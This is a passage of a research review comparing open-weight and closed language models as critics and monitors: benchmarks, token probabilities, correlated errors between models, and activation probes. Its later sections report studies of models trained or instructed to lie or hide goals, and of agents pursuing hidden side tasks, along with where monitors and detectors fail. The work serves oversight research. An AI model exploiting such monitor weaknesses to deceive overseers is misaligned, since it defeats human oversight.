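Two benchmarks from 2026 reverse the usual ranking of open-weight and closed models. Both test whether a model objects to flawed input without being asked to look for flaws. *RPCBench* (2026) gives models requests for recommendations that rest on a false premise, and scores them on noticing the problem, locating it and responding sensibly. Qwen3.5-Plus scored highest of 11 models, at 0.526, followed by two open-weight Qwen3.5 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed the most false premises (60%) but had a lower combined score.

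*MMPCBench* (2026) applies the same idea to inputs with images. The open-weight Qwen3-VL models did best, followed by the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Two other open-weight models, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.6V, were in the lowest group with the closed Doubao model. On average, the models raised no objection to about two-thirds of the flawed inputs.

These results show that closed models don't lead at every kind of critique. But the results are less relevant to an overseer, who explicitly asks the critic to look for errors, because a model that rarely objects unprompted may still be a good critic when asked.

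### Openness itself does not weaken a critic

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change what it computes. If OpenAI published the weights of GPT-5, an overseer who ran them with the same software and settings would get critiques of the same quality. The gap must therefore come from other differences between open-weight and closed models. The companies with the most capable models mostly keep them closed, which would by itself produce a gap.

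Individual models often differ from the average. On the olympiad solutions, the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20B scored 70.9, while the closed models Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4 and 24.7.

Closed models also differ widely in how well they state their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 closed models 200 multiple-choice questions and measured the mean squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, so lower is better. A model that guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than 0.1875, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The benchmark measures a model's confidence in its own answers, and it can't measure the gap between closed and open-weight models because it includes no open-weight ones. But it shows that an overseer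 can't rely on a model's confidence just because the model is closed.

### General ability and size

On the olympiad solutions, the critics ranked roughly in order of their ability to solve very hard maths problems. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking may require a certain level of solving ability. Weak critics failed mostly by accepting wrong steps. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one value, and ByteDance's open-weight Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

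General ability doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because open-weight models have almost caught up at some tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code from language models, concludes that they are no longer far behind at writing correct code. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work on a computer's command line, the reported scores are 90.6% for the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 89.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2% for GLM-5.3. Yet DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found only 33.5% of the issues in *K2-Horizon*'s papers, while GLM-5.3 found 51.5%. The coding scores come from different test set-ups, and reading papers requires other knowledge, but the comparison suggests that a strong coding score is a poor guide to how well a model criticises other kinds of work.

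Larger models are usually better critics than smaller ones in the same family. On Zheng and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5 scored 32.6 with 7 billion parameters and 61.2 with 72 billion, although the 14-billion version slightly outscored the 32-billion one. Size matters less across families. QwQ-32B-Preview beat the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and in *K2-Horizon*, the 743-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 found slightly more issues than the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.

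The makers of closed models rarely disclose how large the models are, so outsiders can't check how much of the gap between open and closed critics is due to size. Size may matter more in practice because it limits which models an overseer has the hardware to run. An overseer who can't run GLM-5.3 might use the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which found 30.7% of the issues. The gap between the critic an overseer can run and the best closed critic may therefore be larger than the gap measured on benchmarks.

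### Reasoning at the time of use

More reasoning helps critics a lot. QwQ-32B-Preview, which reasons at length, scored 71.5 on Zheng and colleagues' test, while Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size from the same maker, scored 49.3. Switching gpt-oss-120B's reasoning setting from low to high raised its score on the olympiad solutions from 61.5 to 74.6. Comparing a model that reasons at length with one that doesn't can therefore show a large gap unrelated to whether their weights are open or closed.

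However, reasoning doesn't explain GPT-5's lead over gpt-oss-120B. GPT-5 improved by 12.3% between its low and high reasoning settings, which implies a score of about 76 on low, slightly better than gpt-oss-120B on high. "Low" may mean a different number of tokens for each model, but low and high are far enough apart that this probably isn't the whole explanation.

Many quick critiques did not replace a careful one. Pandit and colleagues took majority votes over up to 16 low-effort critiques from gpt-oss-20B, and the votes were hardly better than a single such critique. They suggest that checking a proof is sequential work, in which each step needs time. The benefit of more effort can level off, however. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, GPT-5's confidence score (lower is better) improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high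 effort.

### Training for critique

Companies can train a model to solve problems without training it to check solutions. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that the usual reward for a correct final answer has this effect. A model can earn that reward through bad reasoning, and models trained this way often accept invalid proofs. If closed models have had more training in critique, that could explain much of their lead.

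The Chinese company DeepSeek tested what such training can do for an open-weight model. Mathematicians graded proofs as complete (1), sound with minor gaps (0.5) or fatally flawed (0). The critic wrote an analysis of each proof and gave it a grade s′, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for coming close to the human grade s:

reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

A critic could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof a 0 for an invented reason. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker to rate whether the faults in the analysis were real and justified the grade. They multiplied the reward by this rating, m:

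reward = (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

If the critic correctly grades a flawed proof 0 but cites a fault that doesn't exist, the first formula gives a reward of 1, while the second gives 0 if the checker notices the fault isn't real. With the second formula, the average rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed equally accurate. The same checker rated the analyses in training and in this evaluation, so part of the increase may come from the critic learning what the checker accepts.

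Shao and colleagues also provide indirect evidence that the critic was good. They used it to train a model that writes proofs and checks them itself. Mathematicians who marked that model's proofs gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult university competition. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 of its own checks, and when it failed, it usually identified the real faults in its proof. This shows that an open-weight model can become a strong critic of proofs, but not that such a critic matches the best closed ones, because the paper compares how well the models write proofs, not how well they check them.

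Zheng and colleagues ran a more controlled test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It scored 19.9 when asked to criticise solutions. After they trained it on human labels for individual steps, it scored 56.5, almost as high as Llama 3.3, which has ten times as many parameters. The trained version detects errors by scoring each step and doesn't write a critique to explain them.

Specialised checkers can fail badly on harder material. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which also scores individual steps, scored 78.3 on Zheng and colleagues' test but 37.3 on the same task with Pandit and colleagues' olympiad solutions. Training for critique clearly helps, but an overseer should test a specialised checker on the kind of work it will check.

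It is unclear how much of the closed models' lead comes from such training. OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find bugs, but companies publish too little about their current models to allow a comparison. In *MMPCBench*, models from the same family did similarly well regardless of size, which the paper attributes to their shared training. This gives the explanation some support.

### Instruction following and prompts

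A critic can lose points by failing to follow the prompt. To approve a solution, a critic had to return the number −1. On school maths, Llama 3.1 8B approved only 6% of the error-free solutions, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B approved all of them but found only 8% of the errors. Llama may have judged most of the correct solutions to be wrong, or it may have had trouble with the unusual instruction to return −1, and the scores alone don't show which.

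The choice of prompt also affects models differently. Pandit and colleagues tried one prompt that asked for the first wrong step and another that asked for a verdict on every step, from which they took the first step judged wrong. Switching from the first prompt to the second raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. The gap between the two models was therefore about 7 points with the first prompt and 29 with the second.

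The open-weight gpt-oss-20B also benefited, gaining 12 points. Poor instruction following probably explains some of the small models' worst scores, but it is a less convincing explanation for the gap between the strongest models, where gpt-oss-120B trailed GPT-5 with both prompts.

### The general lag

If general ability accounts for much of the gap, open-weight critics should trail closed ones by about as long as open-weight models do in general. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures that lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these levels even earlier with unreleased models.

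How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the subject. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports an average lag of four months in May 2026. It also reports lags of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October and about seven months in visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

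Public benchmarks may also understate the lag. In *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, open-weight models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones. This may be because their makers tune them more closely to public tests. An overseer's own outputs are more like a private test, since no company has trained on them.

The olympiad test gives a rough estimate of how far open-weight critics lag behind closed ones. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and gpt-oss-120B, which scored almost the same, in August. That lag of about four months is similar to the lag for open-weight models in general. But the estimate comes from one pair of models from one company, and most open-weight critics in the test were further behind.

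### When the lag costs more than probabilities gain

Suppose the best closed critics improve by r points of AUROC a month, the best open-weight critic is L months behind, and its token probabilities add g. The open-weight critic with its probabilities then beats the best closed critic without them if:

g > r × L

If r is 0.01, a three-month lag means a loss of 0.03 and a seven-month lag means a loss of 0.07. Merdjanovska and colleagues gained 0.009 by weighting the digits of a stated confidence by their probabilities, which would offset less than one month of lag. A gain of 0.05 would offset five months.

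Progress isn't this steady, so r depends on the task. GPT-5 scored 10 points more than o3 on the olympiad solutions, although OpenAI released the two models only four months apart. On tasks like this, even a short lag makes a critic much weaker, and the critic has to reason before giving its verdict, which makes the verdict's probability less informative. The lag matters little where both critics catch nearly everything, as with the serious issues in *K2-Horizon*, but there are also few missed errors left to find with token probabilities.

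Token probabilities are most likely to make up for open-weight models' lag behind closed models in quick judgements where extra reasoning adds little. In a possible example from Kumar and colleagues, scores based on open-weight models' token probabilities detected wrong clicks with an average AUROC of about 0.73. Closed models' stated confidence reached 0.68, or 0.70 with a two-step prompt. The open-weight models did slightly better even though most of them were small. However, each model scored its own clicks, and some models' mistakes may be easier to detect than others', so the result might differ for a critic that checks another model's output.

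A fair measurement would give all critics the same outputs, the same prompt and the same token limit. It would include closed critics of different ages and score the open-weight critic twice, once from its text alone and once with its probabilities. Suppose the results at a false-alarm rate of 10% were:

| Critic | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| Closed, nine months old | 62% |
| Closed, six months old | 66% |
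| Closed, three months old | 72% |
| Closed, newest | 77% |
| Open-weight, text alone | 66% |
| Open-weight, with probabilities | 72% |

In this example, using token probabilities raises the open-weight critic from the level of a six-month-old closed critic to that of a three-month-old one. The newest closed critic still catches five more errors in every hundred.

Such a test needs many errors, because with only 100 wrong outputs, each percentage in the table would have a standard error of more than four points, and a lead of five points could easily be luck. With 1,000, the standard error would be about 1.4 points. The researchers should also let the closed critics write several critiques of each output and count the verdicts, which recovers some of the gradation that token probabilities provide. If the open-weight critic is still ahead, access to its probabilities helps the overseer more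 than using the newer model does.

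## Errors that models repeat, share or make on purpose

Even a very strong critic may miss an error that it would make itself. Token probabilities give little warning if a model writes the same wrong answer every time, or if its instructions or training make it likely to write something false.

### Wrong answers that a model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's most likely answer to each question and randomly sampled 15 more. If the first answer was wrong and the other 15 all meant the same thing, they called the error self-consistent. They counted these errors on science questions in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

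They then tested detectors on each kind of error separately. The table shows the mean AUROC over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Generator's verdict probability | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the generator's activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |
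| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among repeated answers, did worse than guessing on self-consistent errors. These errors always have zero entropy, so a right answer can tie with them but can't score lower. If a share c of the right answers also has zero entropy, the AUROC is c/2, because ties count as half. For example, if c is 0.9, the AUROC is 0.45.

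Token probabilities can in principle show a model's doubt even when all 15 sampled answers match. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 80% to a wrong one-token answer and 20% to the right one. At this temperature it writes the wrong answer 94% of the time, and all 15 samples match in about 40% of cases. The original probabilities would still show the 20% chance of the right answer. The AUROC of 0.56 suggests that token probabilities didn't help much in practice. The verdict probability did better, which fits the finding of Kumaran and colleagues that a model's later verdict can catch errors its generation probabilities miss.

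A second model helped because self-consistent errors often differ between models. When Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the generator's answer, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined the two probes:

score = (1 − λ) × generator's probe + λ × second model's probe

They chose the weight λ on separate validation data. The benefit was larger when they trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on the other. In that setting, the second model raised AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83.

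In one test on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, a probe on Qwen itself scored 0.825 and a probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874. An overseer who can't see inside a generator may therefore lose little by probing a large open-weight model that reads the generator's answers. Even Llama 3.2 3B, which is much smaller than the generator, raised the combined score to 0.845.

### A model's critique of its own reasoning

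If a model repeats an error because of something it has learned, its critique of its own work may repeat the error too. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models' critiques of their own solutions with their critiques of other models' solutions. Their benchmark, DeltaBench, has 1,236 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to problems in maths, programming, science and general reasoning. The average solution has about 4,400 tokens in 16 sections. Graduates in the relevant subjects marked the faulty sections, and the models acting as critics had to find all of them.

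All three generators were worse at criticising their own solutions than those of the other models. The gap was largest for DeepSeek-R1, whose F1 score was 36% lower on its own reasoning. Part of that gap may be due to the kind of errors it made. Only 3% of DeepSeek-R1's errors were calculation mistakes, which are the easiest for most critics to catch, compared with 18% of QwQ's. But differences in difficulty can't explain why every model did worse on its own work, because the three sets of solutions can't each be harder than the others.

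The models also checked themselves while solving the problems, and about two-thirds of these reflections were useless. Critiques of other models weren't good either. The best critic, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 score of 41 out of 100, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 28 overall. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the absolute scores are probably out of date.

### How often different models make the same mistake

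A critic from another company is only useful against errors it doesn't share. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas picking among the wrong options at random would have given 33%. In a second comparison of 349 models, mostly on questions with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

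Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. According to the regression by Kim and colleagues, two unrelated models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong in the first comparison. Faulty answer keys could explain some of this, because when the key is wrong, two accurate models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error.

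Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity from the models' probabilities for each option. The observed agreement, a, is the chance that the two models choose the same option if each draws one according to its probabilities. The expected agreement, e, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would have:

similarity = (a − e) / (1 − e)

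Suppose two models each give the right one of four options an average probability of 0.8. The agreement expected by chance is then e = 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2)/3 = 0.653. If they actually agree with a probability of 0.74, their similarity is (0.74 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.25. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models were more similar to models of comparable accuracy from other developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

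The pattern also appears in recent closed models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better, for 400 pairs of responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For n judges with an average error correlation ρ, Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information:

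effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the right answer often lost the vote.

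Some measures overstate how often models share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. But much of the error in a forecast comes from chance. Two forecasters who both give a coin toss 50% will always be off by the same amount in the same direction, although neither has made a mistake.

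### Why agreement misleads both perplexity and critique

For an overseer, the important number is the share of the generator's errors that the checker would repeat:

share repeated = P(checker wrong, given generator wrong) × P(same answer, given both wrong)

If the checker gets half of these questions wrong and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it repeats 30% of the generator's errors. The formula also helps explain why the figure is 9.6% in Tan and colleagues' study but 60% in Kim and colleagues'. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% probably includes many that Qwen2.5-14B got wrong and Llama 3.1 70B got right. Open-ended questions also have more possible wrong answers, so two models are less likely to give the same one.

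If both models have wrongly learned that the Volga flows into the Black Sea, the generator's answer will have low cross-model perplexity. If the second model writes a critique, it may work out the answer for itself, reach the same wrong conclusion and approve. The two results look like independent confirmations, but both come from the same error. A critic that checks a map can catch the error because the map is evidence from outside both models.

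A checker's agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right, even if the checker shares some of the model's errors. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, and the checker agrees with 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Of the answers it agrees with, 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.72), or about 8%, are wrong. An overseer who assumed that the checker would repeat only 5% of the errors would expect 1.4% of these answers to be wrong, and would trust them far too much.

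Shared errors also distort the scores that critics give. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. Each judge favoured models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% correct against 41% for the smaller Qwen.

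Open-weight judges could catch some of the errors that frontier judges make. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. The frontier judges erred on about 11% of pairs and the open-weight ones on 34%. Those figures imply that a typical open-weight judge would be right on about 57% of a frontier judge's errors. It would also disagree on about a third of the pairs the frontier judge got right, so fewer than one in five of its objections would be justified. Adding five such judges to six frontier judges raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%.

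### Falsehoods that a model isn't uncertain about

A model can also write something that it represents as false, because the context can make a falsehood the most likely continuation. Suppose a model is instructed to mislead people about rivers. Asked which sea the Volga flows into, it might give "Black" a probability of 0.97, although it would answer "Caspian" without those instructions. Perplexity and entropy would both be low, because the model has little uncertainty about either the fact or what to write.

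A critic that knows the geography can still correct this answer, but it has much less evidence to use when the falsehood concerns the model itself. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) studied two specially trained models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so only its denial was a lie. No critic could tell which model was lying from the reply alone, but a probe on the models' activations distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995.

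To call such a statement a lie, researchers need separate evidence of what the model represents as true. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept as evidence clear information earlier in the conversation, the answer the model gives when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood, or training that should have taught it the fact. This evidence can be wrong. For example, a model trained to deny a goal may have learned only to write the denial, so a probe that finds no lie may be correct.

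### What activations add to text and probabilities

A model computes its token probabilities from the activations in its last layer, so the activations contain all the information in the probabilities and more. An outside overseer can normally read activations only in open-weight models.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the benefit of each level of access in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small lie detectors for four open-weight models that had been instructed to answer either truthfully or deceptively. The detectors were given the text alone, then the text and a summary of its log probabilities, then both of these and the activations of one or more layers. Adding activations from one layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 training examples, detectors without activations reached an AUROC of 0.90.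 Detectors with one layer of activations reached 0.92 with 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000.

That gain overstates what activations would add to a written critique, because the detectors received the text as compressed word counts, while a critic can read the sentences and check the facts. The detectors also transferred badly to other kinds of lies. With full access and the most training data, their mean AUROC was 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on others. On one of the other kinds, detectors with log probabilities did slightly better than those that also had activations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, and attributes it to large differences between types of deception.

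Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on 31 open-weight models that had instructions to lie, and on 13 models that they had trained to conceal a belief or behaviour. One detector used log probabilities: it asked the model 50 unrelated yes/no questions after its reply and looked for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Two others were probes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing scores 0.5:

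| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Every detector did much worse on the trained lies. Balanced accuracy fell partly because Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary replies would raise an alarm. The first probe still scored lies higher than honest replies fairly often, but few lies scored above that threshold.

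A text-based judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It read each model's chain of thought as well as its reply, which gave it an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies where the chain of thought showed the concealed belief. An overseer who sees only the final reply, as with many closed models, couldn't expect the same result.

The poor result for log probabilities may be due to the unrelated questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of the same types of trained model, plus one of their own, and asked directly whether the reply was truthful. The difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, compared with 0.908 for their main probe. So the probability of a verdict can reveal a lie that the generator's perplexity wouldn't, and in this test the probe's access to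 the model's activations gave no advantage on average.

Activations were more useful for monitoring agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, half of which contained a falsehood, and tested the probes on agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. On one benchmark, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, and the best text monitor, which received the agent's actions but not its reasoning, had 0.977. The difference was much larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the side task began than a text monitor using Kimi K3. It also caught more than the agent's own verdict probability did.

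Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as text monitors, but the companies' services blocked too many requests for a fair test. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the best closed models can perform as critics.

An error can be both deliberate and shared. Models developed in China sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and a critic with similar training may fail to flag them. All four types of probe detected these falsehoods with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

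### High stakes and misuse are not deceit

Some of the best evidence for combining probes with text monitors comes from tasks other than lie detection. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm. This differs from detecting lies because a question about chest pain, for example, is high-stakes even if the model answers honestly.

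Their best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets. On the test datasets, it did about as well as medium-sized text monitors with roughly a millionth of the computation, because it used activations the model had already computed. Larger monitors did better than the probe. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best monitor caught 55% of high-stakes conversations and the best probe caught 43%. The prompted monitors' scores came from the probabilities they gave to two possible verdicts, so they weren't pure black-box checks either.

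McKenzie and colleagues then sent the conversations with middling probe scores to a text monitor and averaged the two scores. This worked better than either method alone for the same amount of computation. Adding the monitor helped even when it was weaker than the probe, which they take as a sign that the two make different errors. But some of the gain may come from averaging out noise.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit at Google DeepMind, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes were built to detect requests to misuse Gemini 2.5 Flash for cyberattacks, and were about as accurate as text classifiers based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the 8% of requests with the least certain probe scores, the error rate was lower than with either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google now uses such probes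 in Gemini, but an outside overseer couldn't, because the model is closed and outsiders can't read its activations.

A probe may also outperform a text monitor because of its training. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, in a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, compared probes with GPT-5.2 on nine tasks that involve a model's written reasoning, such as predicting whether it is about to stop. Probes and other trained classifiers did better on six of the nine. The researchers had looked for tasks on which GPT-5.2 falls short, so this result doesn't show how often probes do better in general.

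On the stopping task, all the probes had an AUROC above 0.90 on unfamiliar material, while GPT-5.2 did worse than guessing, mainly because it predicted that the reasoning would soon end in at least 93% of cases, when the true share was half. But a simple classifier based on word frequencies, with no access to activations, also beat GPT-5.2 on this task and on average over the seven main tasks. The classifier's advantage came from training on labelled examples, which an overseer can also collect from a closed model if the service returns the text of the model's reasoning.
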